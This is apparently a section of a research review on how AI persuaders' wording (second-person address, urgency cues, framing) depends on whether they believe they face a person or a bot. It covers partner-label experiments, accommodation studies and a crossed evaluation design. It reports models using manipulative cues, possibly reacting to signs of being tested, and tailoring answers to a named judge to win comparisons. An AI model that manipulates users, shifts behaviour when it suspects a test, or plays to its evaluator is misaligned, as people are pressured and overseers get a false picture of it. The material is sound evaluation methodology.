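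Akbulut and colleagues report cue rates with simulated participants by condition and country, but not by persona. If resistance raised the rates, they should be much higher with the two high-resistance personas than with the other two. If all four personas produced similar rates, a difference in Gemini's prompts would become a more likely explanation. So would a reaction to something all simulated participants share, such as their writing style or signs that the conversation is a test.

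Even without that breakdown, the study is evidence against assuming that a model uses more manipulative wording with a live person. If the prompts matched, the same model used more of it with an artificial partner in both steering conditions. The study covers one model in one domain, so it doesn't establish that models are generally less manipulative with people. A simulation made up only of low-resistance personas might have produced the opposite result.

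## Experiments that change only what the model is told about its partner

The DeepMind study couldn't separate the effect of Gemini's beliefs about its partners from the effect of the partners' behavior. A more direct test of belief keeps the partner the same and changes a few words in the model's prompt. If the model's output then changes, the new words are the likely cause.

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 changed only, or almost only, what the model was told about its partner. In those below, the models explained maths problems, answered questions or played games, and did not try to persuade anyone. Most of the researchers measured choices, and none of them counted second-person address or urgency cues.

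### Recognising another model from its writing

Choi, Li and colleagues (2025) define interlocutor awareness in *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* as a model's ability to infer who its partner is and what that partner is like. They tested whether models could recognise one another unaided, and then what changed when the prompt named the partner.

The recognition test used nine models from five families: GPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral. One model completed a task, and another read the result and picked which of the five families it came from, or "Cannot Identify". The tasks, 100 from each of six collections, included maths problems, code, news summaries and political questions.

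Models were best at recognising their own family, many with over 90% accuracy, but a model can score 100% on this measure by attributing every text to its own family. The F1 score also penalises wrongly claiming other families' texts, and the GPT models scored only 0.37 on maths solutions from their own family. Always answering "GPT" would score about 0.33 if GPT models wrote a fifth of the solutions. In a related check, the GPT models scored between 0 and 0.02 on the other four families, as they would if they named themselves nearly every time. The Claude models were more discriminating, scoring 0.42 on Claude texts and 0.41 on GPT texts, although they still scored almost nothing on DeepSeek and Llama.

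Familiarity helped models identify the author model's family. On average, they were right 33.8% of the time if the author model was released before their own training data ended, and 14.9% of the time if it was released later. Random guessing among six options would be right about 17% of the time.

Choi and colleagues also had models chat with an unknown partner for up to three turns, without asking directly who it was. Most of the models got better at identifying their partner over the conversation, though the GPT and Claude models did not improve consistently. But the researchers had already told the models in the prompt that the partner was "another AI", and they listed only model families as possible authors in the main test. These results therefore don't show whether a persuader would notice on its own that it was talking to a person.

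### Explanations for a named solver

In the next task, one model (the sender) explained a competition maths problem to another (the solver), which saw only the explanation and had to give the answer. The sender's prompt either named the solver or called it "another agent". Choi and colleagues used 100 problems, four senders and six solvers, and repeated the whole test three times.

Solvers generally did better when the sender knew their name. The improvement was up to 10% for weaker solvers such as Mistral 7B and negligible for strong ones such as DeepSeek R1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanations worked about equally well either way. Only the sender's prompt differed between the two conditions, so a consistent improvement must come from the text of the explanations. The result is therefore better evidence of a change in writing than a choice in a game would be.

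But an explanation can help a solver for reasons unrelated to how it is worded. One problem asked for the probability that three dice add up to 16, and the prompt told the sender not to reveal the final answer. When OpenAI's o4-mini was told that the solver was Mistral, it worked through the whole count and gave the answer, 6/216. When it was told that the solver was "another agent", it left the last steps to the solver. Choi and colleagues suggest that o4-mini may have known Mistral was too weak to solve the problem alone. If so, o4-mini did adapt to its partner, but it changed the content of its explanation more than the register.

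The researchers describe the change in wording from examples, without counting anything. They report that o4-mini tended to write shorter explanations, with more prose and fewer bullet points and equations, when it wasn't told who the solver was. The two pairs of explanations printed in the paper fit this poorly. Both explanations for an unnamed solver use labelled steps and equations, and the one about dice is longer than the one for Mistral.

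The printed pairs also differ in their use of "you", which appears only in the explanations for the unnamed solver. For example, the dice explanation for Mistral begins "We roll three standard six-sided dice", while the one for the unnamed solver begins "You have three fair six-sided dice". Two pairs are far too few to establish a pattern, especially since the same prompt can produce different text each time. But Choi and colleagues have published their data, so anyone could count "you" across all the explanations.

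Both versions of the prompt told the sender to tailor its explanation to the solver's "capabilities and characteristics". The experiment therefore shows that models can use a partner's name when asked to adapt, but not that they would adapt without being asked.

### Answers for a named judge

Choi and colleagues also had models answer 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, a collection of conversations in which people had compared chatbots. Each model answered every question twice. One prompt included the words "Your output will be evaluated by" and the name of the model that would judge the answer, while the other called the judge "Anonymous". The judge then chose between the two answers. Here, neither prompt included an explicit instruction to tailor the answer.

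For each pair of models, the researchers divided the number of times the named judge preferred the answer written for it by the number of times it did not. Most of these ratios were above 1, so the judge usually preferred the answer written for it. DeepSeek did worse when it was told that it would be judging itself, winning about 39 comparisons in 100, a ratio of 0.63. With only 100 questions, chance could easily produce a single ratio from 0.7 to 1.5, so the overall pattern is more informative than any one pair.

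In all the printed examples, the judge is o4-mini, which favored detailed answers. Claude and Llama wrote longer answers when they were told its name, while DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3 wrote shorter ones and lost. Choi and colleagues conclude that Claude and Llama better predicted what o4-mini prefers. This is plausible, but two answers to the same question usually differ somewhat anyway, and comparing pairs of answers written under identical prompts would have measured that variation.

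In one example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was asked about growing conditions for wild sugarcane. It ended its answer for the anonymous judge by asking whether the reader would like more information, but left the question out when it was told that o4-mini was the judge. Claude may have changed how it addressed its audience because a judge has no use for an offer of further help. Llama didn't make the same change when asked for the most interesting fact it knew. Both of its answers end with an offer to continue, but the fact changed from an immortal jellyfish to mirror neurons.

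In a third task, on security, knowing the partner's name had no clear overall benefit. The named partner was a language model in all three tasks, so the study does not compare a person with a bot.

### Naming the same city as a person, a model or a copy

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) told models in some conditions that the other player was a person. They gave 16 models 12 open questions, such as naming a city or a colour, under three treatments. In the picking treatment, any valid answer would do. In the coordination treatment, the researchers promised a reward only if another player gave the same answer, and in the divergence treatment only if the other player gave a different one. Each model answered each question 50 times per treatment, giving 28,800 responses in total. The researchers also recruited 301 people in the US to do the same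 tasks for a small payment.

The measure was the agreement rate, the probability that two independent answers match. For models, the table shows how often separate runs of the same model agreed.

| Treatment | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Picking | 14% | 58% |
| Coordination | 31% | 72% |
| Divergence | 4% | 27% |

Models and people both agreed more when the rules rewarded agreement and less when the rules penalised it. The researchers preregistered their main hypotheses and analyses, which makes it harder to select favourable results.

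In this main experiment, the prompts described the other player as "another LLM". In an additional experiment, the researchers replaced this with "another person" or with "another person, who is using an identical copy of you", so the label for a copy also mentions a person. The next table shows how much each label changed the average agreement rate, in percentage points, compared with "another LLM".

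| Stated identity | Coordination | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| "another person" | +0.9 | +1.2 |
| "another person, who is using an identical copy of you" | +1.7 | −2.0 |

None of these average effects is statistically significant, but models without special training in step-by-step reasoning became significantly better at giving different answers when told they faced a copy.

The labels had a larger effect on the models' written reasoning. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified what the reasoning assumed about the other player. Under each label, the reasoning most often either matched the label or didn't mention the other player's identity. When it matched, it treated the other player as a language model if the prompt said "another LLM", as a human if the prompt said "another person", and as a copy under the copy label.

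The copy label also made the models reason for longer. By the paper's count, they wrote 36% more sentences in the divergence treatment and 18% more in the coordination treatment than when they were told their partner was "another LLM". With "another person", the changes were only −3% and +5%. This makes sense, because when a player has to give a different answer from its copy, any clever choice will also occur to the copy. With the copy label, the models also talked more about choosing at random.

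These texts are private reasoning by players who never exchanged messages. But they show that a model can write at length about its partner's identity and then make much the same choice regardless. So if a persuader's notes mention a human reader, that doesn't establish that the model adapted its message to that reader.

The agreement rate could also miss changes in which answers the models gave, so the small effects in the table don't rule out that the label caused such changes. Even when the prompt said "another person", the researchers compared each model's answers with other answers from the same model. Half of the people in the coordination treatment named New York, while the models most often named Paris. If a model switched from Paris to New York in every run because the prompt said its partner was a person, its agreement rate would stay at 100%.

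### Guessing lower against machines

Other experiments found much larger effects on choices. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) used a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. If the others pick at random, the average will be about 50, so the best guess is about 33. If the others have all worked that out, the best guess is 22. Repeating this reasoning indefinitely leads to 0, the game's equilibrium. The best guess depends on how many steps of reasoning a player expects from the others.

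Kim asked 28 models for a strategic guess "considering you're playing against" one of three kinds of opponent: "humans", "other AI models" or "AI models like you". Kim tested each model 50 times with each label, for 4,200 trials. There were no actual opponents, so only the label could affect the guess. The table gives the median guesses of six of the models.

| Model | "humans" | "other AI models" | "AI models like you" |
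|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 20 | 14.4 | 11 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 15 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 15 | 3 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 9 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5 | 21.8 | 0 | 0 |

Kim classifies 21 of the 28 models as self-aware because they guessed significantly lower against AI models than against humans, and no higher against models like themselves than against AI models in general. For these 21, the typical median guess was 20 against humans and 0 against other AI models. The effect is very large (Cohen's *d* of 2.58, where 0.8 usually counts as large), but Kim selected these models partly for showing it. Across all 28 models, the gap between the medians was still large, averaging about 12 points, and 23 models guessed significantly lower against AI models than against humans. The models whose guesses did not change with the label were mostly older or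 smaller.

The evidence that models consider themselves more rational than other AI models is weaker. Among the 21 selected models, adding the words "like you" lowered the median guess by an average of only 1.15 points. Twelve of these models already had a median guess of 0, which couldn't go lower, but 11 of them guessed 0 more consistently when the opponents were described as "like you".

Self-awareness isn't needed to explain most of this. People in such experiments typically guess between 22 and 33, so a guess of about 20 is a sensible reply to them, just as 0 is a sensible reply to perfect reasoners. Teo (2026) argues in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* that models retrieve the solutions to famous games from their training text instead of working them out. If this is right, the word "humans" may lead the model to retrieve textbook accounts of human play, while "AI models" leads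 it to retrieve the theoretical solution. The label would still change the guess, so the model would still have a belief about its opponents under the behavioural definition of belief.

The same label affects people. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), people played a three-player version of the game knowing that their opponents were ChatGPT and Claude. According to Teo's literature review, people choose significantly lower numbers against language models than against other people. But ChatGPT and Claude had both guessed 50 in this experiment, so anyone who expected them to reason perfectly was mistaken. Models trained on human writing could have learned the same stereotype about machines.

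Kim analysed only the numbers. He speculates that models with a low opinion of human reasoning might over-explain to people, which would be a change in wording, but the experiment doesn't test this. Each response included written reasoning, which Kim has published. Other researchers could look for differences in its language, but they would be studying how models reason about people, not how models write to them.

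### Playing against oneself

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, told models that their partner was either another AI or themselves. Their models played a public goods game, in which two players each receive 10 points a round and decide how many to put into a common pot. The game multiplies the pot by 1.6 and splits it equally. If a player contributes *C* points and the two players together contribute *T*, that player earns

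> (10 − *C*) + 1.6*T*/2

A player gets back only 0.8 points for each point they contribute, so keeping everything is the selfish choice. But if both players contribute everything, each earns 16 points instead of 10.

In the first study, GPT-4o played against Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played against Qwen3. In one condition, the prompt said "You will play a game with one other AI agent". In the other, it falsely named the model itself as the partner, so GPT-4o's prompt said "You will play a game with GPT-4o". The prompts also told each model to prioritise the collective good, told it to prioritise its own payoff, or gave it neither instruction. Each pair played 100 games of 20 rounds for each of the nine combinations of these instructions in both conditions, for a total of 3,600 games.

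The table shows how many more points per round the models contributed when they were told they were playing themselves, in games where both players had the same instructions. The second study repeated the first with reworded prompts and other changes.

| Study and instructions | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 4 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, collective good | −2.25 | −0.44 | −1.10 | −2.83 |
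| First, rules only | +0.51 | +0.47 | +0.19 | +0.11 |
| First, own payoff | +2.98 | +3.25 | +1.96 | +2.64 |
| Second, collective good | −0.47 | −0.26 | +0.35 | −0.08 |
| Second, rules only | +0.30 | +0.18 | −0.17 | −0.40 |
| Second, own payoff | +0.15 | +0.53 | −0.47 | −0.63 |

In the first study, models instructed to act collectively contributed less when they were told they were playing themselves, while models instructed to act selfishly contributed more. (Long and Teplica write that contributions also fell in the selfish games, but their table shows increases for all four models.) Being told this made little difference when models were given only the rules, so the study shows no general tendency for models to be kinder to themselves.

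Both players received the same kind of label and learned the total contribution after each round, so from the second round on, a model could be responding to changes in its partner's play as well as to the partner's supposed name. The average contribution in the first round would be a cleaner measure of the label's effect. The models exchanged no messages, so the experiment measured how they cooperated, not how they addressed each other.

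### What else a label suggests

Labeling the partner may give a model more information than the experimenter intended. A prompt that specifically mentions that the partner is human also suggests that this matters and that the model should act on it. Psychologists call such hints demand characteristics. A model told "your partner is a human volunteer" might write "you" more often because it treats the phrase as an instruction to be personable. Its belief about the partner would then only partly explain the change.

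Kim's prompt is especially open to this objection because it asks the model to choose its strategy "considering" who the opponents are. The paper also reports the label inconsistently, as "other AI models" in the prompts printed in the methods but "advanced AI models" in the results. If the prompts did include the word "advanced", they practically told the models to expect strong opponents.

There is some direct evidence that models notice such hints. In their first study, Long and Teplica repeated the rules and the partner's name before every round. In a few of the games where Claude Sonnet 4 supposedly faced itself, it began to comment on the repetition, writing in one round, "This is the SEVENTH reminder about the game rules". It took the reminders to mean that competition was being emphasized more. In other rounds it wondered what "the human" meant by restating the rules, treating the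 author of the prompt as a second party whose wishes it had to work out. Such remarks appeared in only a few dozen rounds out of many thousands, but models may also react to hints without mentioning them.

Long and Teplica ran their second study partly for this reason. They had another model rephrase the prompts, stopped repeating the rules and the partner's name, and no longer asked for reasoning before each contribution. Averaged over all four models and all nine combinations of instructions, the size of the label's effect fell from 1.8 points to 0.4. In the selfish games, the effect reversed for Llama and Qwen. This suggests that much of the original effect depended on how the prompt presented the label, but they changed several things at once, and no longer asking for written reasoning could account for some of the drop.

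The new prompts also introduced a problem. They used the phrases "against another AI" and "your opponent", but when they identified the partner by the model's own name, they used "with", which sounds more cooperative than "against" whoever the partner is.

Kim answers a version of the objection by arguing that the results reflect self-modelling, not a reaction to surface cues. His reasons are that the ordering of humans, other AI models and the model itself was so consistent across 21 models, and that the response to "like you" was so specific. This isn't convincing, because he chose the 21 models because they showed most of that ordering, and "like you" is itself a cue. He acknowledges that the results may depend on the phrase and other details of the prompt, and calls for tests with different wording.

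Ballestero and colleagues' results are a better reason to doubt that labels work purely by suggestion. Their prompts mentioned the other player in passing, as part of the rules, and the label changed the models' reasoning but hardly affected how often they agreed. A label in the prompt is evidently not enough by itself to change a model's behaviour. The comparison with Kim's study is loose, though, because the two games reward different kinds of reasoning about the other player.

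The distinction may not matter much to a company that deploys a persuader. If its prompt says that the user is human, the whole sentence affects what the model writes, including any hint it carries. The distinction matters more when testing whether the model's belief about its partner affects its writing, because that test should change only the information about the partner. An experimenter can weaken the hint by listing the partner's identity among other details and using matching phrases for people and bots. It would also help to vary a detail that should be irrelevant, such as the partner's home town. If the persuader's use of "you" changes as much with the home town as with the word "human", its belief about facing a person is probably not the reason.

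## How the partner's own writing shapes the reply

A persuader sees the partner's replies as well as the label in the prompt. It may start to write in a style similar to the partner's, whether it believes the partner is a person or a bot.

### Adjusting to an audience and adjusting to its words

Howard Giles founded communication accommodation theory in 1973. According to the summary in *Mirroring Minds* (2026), a study of Reddit communities, speakers move towards a partner's style to seek approval, or away from it to stress that they are different. People often do this unconsciously, according to later work by Giles and colleagues cited in *Do language models accommodate their users?* (Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth, 2025).

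In Bell's audience design, speakers adjust their style to who they think is listening, so they can begin before anyone has answered. Someone leaving a message for a new doctor can choose formal words without having heard the doctor speak, but would need a sample of the doctor's style to copy it.

The two kinds of adjustment overlap, because people also expect a partner to talk in a certain way. *Mind the Style* (2026), a study of how people write to chatbots, describes models of conversation in which speakers first adjust to the norms they expect, then react to whether the partner follows those norms. A person who expects a chatbot to be literal-minded may write stiffly at first and loosen up if it makes a joke.

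### People writing to an AI and to each other

An experiment on human writers shows how hard it can be to tell the two apart. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people each play seven games of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players chose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the other player earned nothing. After every round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing.

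Some participants played against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and others against each other, and the instructions told them which. In one version of each setup, the players could chat before every round. A rule-based program then checked everything a player wrote before a round for 12 kinds of content. For most kinds, the program agreed with the final human labels at least as well as two human coders had agreed with each other.

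The table shows how often players' contributions contained six of these kinds of content. The last column covers the AI's side of the chats.

| Content | People to the AI | People to a person | The AI to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals to cooperate | 35.2% | 19.5% | 54.5% |
| Promises | 27.1% | 45.2% | 99.2% |
| Questions about strategy | 30.2% | 16.7% | 2.4% |
| Reasoning about payoffs | 13.8% | 5.5% | 68.3% |
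| Talk of credibility | 12.1% | 2.3% | 13.2% |
| Social or emotional remarks | 19.1% | 8.9% | 6.5% |

People reasoned about payoffs more than twice as often with the AI as with each other. The AI wrote long, strategic messages, while messages between people had a median length of two words. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that people may have been responding to the AI's writing rather than thinking harder because they faced a machine.

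The figures for the AI's messages only partly fit this suggestion. The AI proposed cooperation and discussed payoffs far more than a human partner did, and people did more of both when writing to it. But it made a promise almost every time, and people made promises to it less often than to each other. They also asked it more questions and made more social remarks, although it did little of either. People therefore weren't simply imitating the AI, though they may well have been responding to its text, since a long plan tends to prompt questions.

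Players had 40 seconds to chat with a person and 120 seconds with the AI, to allow for its response time. The extra time left room for more content of every kind, so it can't explain the drop in promises. The two groups also came from different universities.

The paper's significance tests don't separate the effect of the partner from that of timing, because they compare the chats between people with a third condition, in which people talked to the AI only once per game. For example, people accepted an agreement in 17.7% of their contributions to a person and 38.2% of those to the AI in the once-per-game condition, a highly significant difference. When people could talk to the AI before every round, the figure was only 18.8%. Payoff reasoning also fell sharply with the same change in timing, from 32.4% to 13.8%.

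These chats show only that the partner's text can explain a difference between audiences, even when the writers know exactly whom they are addressing. Nobody counted second-person address in the chats.

### How closely language models match their partners

Language models match their partners' wording too. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured this in conversations between real users and two older ChatGPT models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. They came from WildChat, the collection that Huang also used, and covered eight languages. For any feature, such as a personal pronoun, the score is

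> P(reply has it | previous message has it) − P(reply has it)

A score of 0.086 means a reply is 8.6 percentage points more likely to contain a personal pronoun when the previous message contained one than it is overall. The table gives the scores for English, with two collections of conversations between people for comparison. Function words are common grammatical words such as pronouns, articles and conjunctions.

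| Feature | ChatGPT matching users | Users matching ChatGPT | People matching people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal pronouns | 0.086 | 0.048 | 0.019 to 0.028 |
| Negations | 0.213 | 0.081 | −0.005 to 0.012 |
| Function words, average | 0.068 | 0.035 | 0.020 to 0.036 |
| Frequent nouns | 0.442 | 0.141 | 0.103 to 0.132 |

ChatGPT matched its users' function words about twice as closely as they matched its own, and their nouns three times as closely. The result for nouns makes it more plausible that the copies of Gemini in the betrayal game kept writing "rotation" because they were echoing each other. But shared nouns can also come from a shared topic, since an answer to a question about a file will usually mention the file. Length may also matter, because a longer reply has more chances to repeat a word from the question. The ChatGPT conversations contained about ten times as much text as the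 technical support chats in the comparison, for the same number of conversations and turns.

Personal pronouns are the closest of these features to second-person address, but they also include "I", "we" and "they", so a reply can match the category without repeating the word. For example, a user who writes "my landlord won't fix the boiler" will probably get an answer about what "you" can do. The user's message prompts the "you", even though the model isn't copying the user's style.

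The score also gives a rough idea of how large a difference between a bot and a person could arise this way. If a share *m* of all messages contains a personal pronoun, replies to messages with and without one differ by

> score / (1 − *m*)

Blevins doesn't report *m*. If it were one half, the gap would be about 17 percentage points. A bot that never used personal pronouns and a person who always did could then get noticeably different replies, even if the model didn't classify either one as a bot or a person. This estimate assumes that the partner's wording causes the whole association, although some of it comes from the topic.

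Other models may match pronouns less closely. Blevins and colleagues had 16 models from Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3 families take over one speaker's part in existing dialogues. Where *a* and *b* are the shares of personal pronouns in two successive messages, they measured similarity as

> 1 − |*a* − *b*| / (*a* + *b*)

so two messages with the same share score 1. In everyday dialogues, the original human replies averaged 0.555 and randomly chosen ones 0.491. The eight models trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are, scored between 0.535 and 0.608. The largest of these in each family scored 0.575 and 0.535, neither of them significantly different from the human replies. So the models did match pronouns, but the largest chatbot-style ones did so about as much as people do.

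A model could do all of this without representing its partner. Blevins and colleagues think the cause is training on complete documents, often by a single author, which teaches models to continue a text in the style it already has. *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner* (Kandra, Demberg and Koller, 2025) makes a similar argument about grammar. The researchers gave copies of GPT-4o different styles and had them discuss what makes a good day, without telling them to adapt to each other. They then took grammatical structures from the second half of each conversation and checked whether the other speaker had used them in the first half. For a structure of average frequency, the odds that the other speaker had used it were about 22% higher than in an unrelated conversation, compared with about 26% higher in human phone calls.

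Kandra and colleagues argue that GPT-4o has no explicit representation of its partner's language and bases each message on the conversation so far. Their experiment doesn't test this directly, but every partner was another copy of GPT-4o, so a belief about whether the partner was a bot or a person can't explain why the copies' language grew more alike.

However, models don't match every feature of a partner's writing. In *Syntactic Complexity Convergence in Dialogue*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether two speakers' sentences become more similar in complexity between the start and end of a conversation. They did in conversations between people. In conversations between people and chatbots, no individual measure, such as the depth of a sentence's grammatical structure, converged significantly, although a pattern did appear across the measures combined. This need not conflict with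 the other results, because a model that adapts fully in its first reply leaves no gap to close later. In Blevins's English data, ChatGPT's matching of function words did not change significantly over the conversation.

### One rule, two partners

Some persuaders are designed to match their partner's writing style. In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, Havin and Kleinman (2025) had a bot based on GPT-4 discuss policy questions with people in Hebrew on the messaging app Telegram. A second model shortened and rephrased each message to mirror the user's style before it was sent. A persuader like this would write differently to a bot than to a person in almost any comparison.

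To see how, suppose that the seller of the annual rail ticket uses a persuader with one fixed rule. It must write "you" or "your" exactly as many times as the last message used a first- or second-person pronoun. A purchasing bot sends "Offer incomplete. State price and refund terms." That message contains no such pronouns, so the persuader replies:

> The annual ticket costs £600. Unused months are refundable.

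A commuter sends "I'd like to save money, but I'm not sure I'll keep my job past the summer. What do you think?" That contains five, so the reply is:

> The annual ticket costs £600. If you lose your job, you can return it and get a refund for the months you haven't used.

The rule doesn't mention humans. If the commuter had typed "price? refund?", the persuader would have sent the first reply. But a researcher who counted the words would find that the persuader addressed the human in the second person five times and the bot never, and might report that it speaks more directly to humans. Real models match their partners only partly, so they would show a smaller difference in the same direction.

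### What matching cannot explain

A persuader that writes first can't match its partner's writing, because the partner hasn't written anything yet. Suppose it tends to open with "You could save £120" when the prompt describes the partner as a person, and "Annual tickets save £120" when the prompt describes a bot. If this difference holds up over many conversations, the likely cause is the stated identity, including any hint it carries about how to behave, or something else that differed between the prompts.

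A model can also match the style of the rest of the prompt. An experimenter might write friendly instructions for a study with volunteers and terse ones for a test with bots, and the model might pick up the tone of each. Comparing first messages isolates the effect of stated identity only if the prompts are otherwise the same.

The studies of matching provide little evidence about first messages. In WildChat the user writes first, and Blevins and colleagues always gave their models at least five earlier turns. Anwar and Georgalos don't analyse opening messages separately. They report that people cooperated in the first round of each game 89% of the time with the AI and 83% with a person, but the players had already chatted by then. Participants also met a new partner in each game, so from the second game on, their opening messages could reflect how earlier partners had written.

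One study, *When Harry Meets Superman* (Occhipinti, Guerini and Nissim, 2025), does compare a description of the partner with the partner's own words. It gave a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, short biographies of two characters and had it write their conversation. A judge model then had to pick one speaker's biography out of three. With dialogue from real films, the judge was right 80.5% of the time when it saw the other character's biography but not their lines, 58.8% when it saw the lines but not the biography, and 57.7% when it saw neither. The other character's biography also helped more than their lines with dialogue written by a version of Llama trained on film scripts.

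Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the model tailors what it writes to the partner's biography. But the judge may have relied on the biographies alone. If Sally's biography describes her friendship with Harry, the judge can pick Harry's biography without reading their conversation. The study also measures how recognisable a speaker is, not how the speaker addresses anyone. It is therefore weak evidence that a partner's description affects a model's register more than the partner's writing does.

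A persuader might also open the same way with people and bots, and write to them differently only from its second message on. The partner's text would then be the likely cause, but the persuader could be either matching that text or using it to infer that the partner is human.

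## How to separate belief about the audience from reaction to it

Replacing a bot with a person changes both what the prompt says about the partner and what the partner writes. To find out how much each affects the persuader's wording, an experimenter has to vary them separately.

### The crossed design

The experiment needs four groups of conversations. The persuader's prompt describes its partner as a bot in two groups and as a human in the other two. Under each description, the partner is actually a bot in one group and a person in the other. Researchers randomly assign each conversation to a group and keep the task, topics, message format and rest of the prompt the same.

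The table shows invented results for a persuader that sells annual rail tickets. The numbers are uses of "you" and "your" per 100 words.

| | Facing a bot | Facing a human |
|---|---|---|
| Told "bot" | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Told "human" | 2.6 | 4.8 |

A plain comparison would include only the two groups with true labels, bots at 2.0 and people at 4.8. A researcher might see the difference of 2.8 and report that the model addresses people more than twice as directly as bots because of its belief that they are people.

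The other two groups show that this is mostly wrong. Changing the label from "bot" to "human" adds 2.6 − 2.0 = 0.6 when the partner is a bot and 4.8 − 4.0 = 0.8 when the partner is human, for an average of 0.7. Changing the actual partner adds 4.0 − 2.0 = 2.0 under the "bot" label and 4.8 − 2.6 = 2.2 under the "human" label, for an average of 2.1. Together they account for the whole difference:

> 0.7 + 2.1 = 2.8

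A quarter of the difference therefore comes from the label and three quarters from the partner. The two averages add up to the plain difference whatever numbers are in the table.

The label adds 0.8 with a human partner and 0.6 with a bot. The 0.2 difference is the interaction, the extra change that appears only when the label and the partner change together. It might arise because the persuader gives more weight to the word "human" when its partner also writes like a person.

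An interaction this small is very hard to detect. Suppose there are 100 conversations per group, and the rate of "you" varies between conversations in the same group with a standard deviation of 2. The standard error, the typical size of a chance error, is then 0.2 for the label effect and 0.4 for the interaction. A label effect of 0.7 would be 3.5 times its standard error, but an interaction of 0.2 would be only half of its own. Detecting the interaction as reliably as the label effect would take 49 times as many conversations.

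### When the persuader doubts the label

The 0.7 measures the effect of what the persuader is told about its partner, which may differ from the effect of what it believes. A persuader told that it faces a bot may decide that it faces a person when the partner writes "sorry, my bus is here". If it then starts writing as it would to a person, the change counts as a reaction to the partner in this design, even though a new belief about the partner caused it.

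Style alone can change what people believe about a partner. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), participants played a communication game with either a person or GPT-5. 84% of those playing with a person believed their partner was human, compared with 12% of those playing with GPT-5 under its default instructions. When GPT-5 was instructed to keep its descriptions very short and use analogies, 59% believed it was human. A language model reading its partner's messages could be misled in the same way.

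An experimenter can check for this by giving a copy of the persuader the finished transcript and asking how likely it is that the partner was human. Using a copy keeps the question out of the messages that the experimenter counts. Suppose the average answer is 20% under the "bot" label and 80% under the "human" label. The label then moved the persuader's belief by only 60 points, and a complete change of belief would be worth about

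> 0.7 / (0.8 − 0.2) ≈ 1.2

uses per 100 words. Medical researchers make the same correction in drug trials when some patients don't take the drug. It works only if the label affects wording through belief alone, so a hint to be personable in the word "human" would spoil it. The model's answer may also be a poor guide to the information that shaped its messages.

The label can also affect the persuader's wording through the partner's replies. If the "human" label leads the persuader to open with a question about the commuter's plans, the commuter will write about those plans, and the persuader's next reply will probably contain more "you". Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026), in *AI-human hybrid conversations*, found that AI participants can change what people write. In online discussions among 221 students, the average similarity between the students' contributions was 0.40 without AI agents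 and 0.30 to 0.31 with them. An experimenter who wants to measure only the direct effect of the label therefore has to keep the partner's replies from changing with it.

The human partners' beliefs about the persuader matter too. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that users' messages to human agents scored 14.5% higher for politeness and formality and 5.3% higher for grammar than messages to language model assistants. If one group of participants thinks the persuader is a person and another thinks it is an AI, the two groups may write differently and the persuader may respond to that difference, so all participants should get the same description of the persuader.

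### Measuring the three features

A program can measure second-person address by counting "you", "your", "yours", "yourself" and contractions such as "you'll". The count should exclude "thank you", which is a polite formula, and phrases such as "you never know", where "you" addresses nobody in particular. Since the customer service agent in the study by Seshadri and colleagues was polite more often with simulated customers than with people, "thank you" alone could produce a difference between audiences. Counting pronouns also misses commands such as "buy today", which address the reader without one. Software that analyses grammar can find most commands, and a person should check a sample.

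The experimenter should fix the word list before looking at the data. Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, compared persuasive texts by people and by language models on 196 linguistic features. This is a good way to look for unexpected differences, but even if no feature really differed, testing each one at the usual 5% threshold would flag about ten.

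Word lists are bad at detecting urgency. They can flag "How are you today?" because it contains "today", and miss "I can't hold this for you", which pressures the reader without any obvious urgent word. Human or model raters have to read each message and decide whether it pushes for a quick decision. They also need the facts of the offer to tell a real closing date from an invented one.

The raters should be blind to which group a message came from. They should see the persuader's messages in random order and without the partner's replies, because a misspelt reply would reveal that the partner was human. Some of the persuader's own messages will still contain clues, such as a reference to the partner's job. Asking the raters afterwards to guess each message's group shows how well the blinding worked.

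Framing needs a separate question for each contrast, such as whether the message stresses a gain, a loss, both or neither. The form of the question matters. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), a model read each persuasion transcript and listed its three main strategies from a set of eight, which included scarcity and emotion. This gives a rough profile of a persuader's style but can't show how often they used scarcity. A transcript with one deadline and plenty of evidence, credibility and emotion would probably get no mark for scarcity. A transcript with only one strategy would still get three marks if the rater followed the instruction.

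Two raters should judge at least a sample of the messages independently. Simple percentages make their agreement look too good when a feature is rare. Suppose each rater finds an urgency cue in 10 of 100 messages, but they pick the same message only 5 times. They still agree on 90 messages, because both found nothing in 85. If each had marked 10 messages at random, they would have agreed on about 82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

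> (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

Kappa has the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha, so these raters agree only moderately about urgency.

Studies don't always report enough to work out how often annotators agreed. Modzelewski and colleagues trained two annotators on 50 practice sentences, then had them independently check whether 200 summary sentences matched their source texts. Both annotators accepted about 91% of the sentences, but the paper doesn't say whether they both rejected the rest or disagreed about them. The figure is therefore a better measure of the sentences' quality than of the annotators' agreement.

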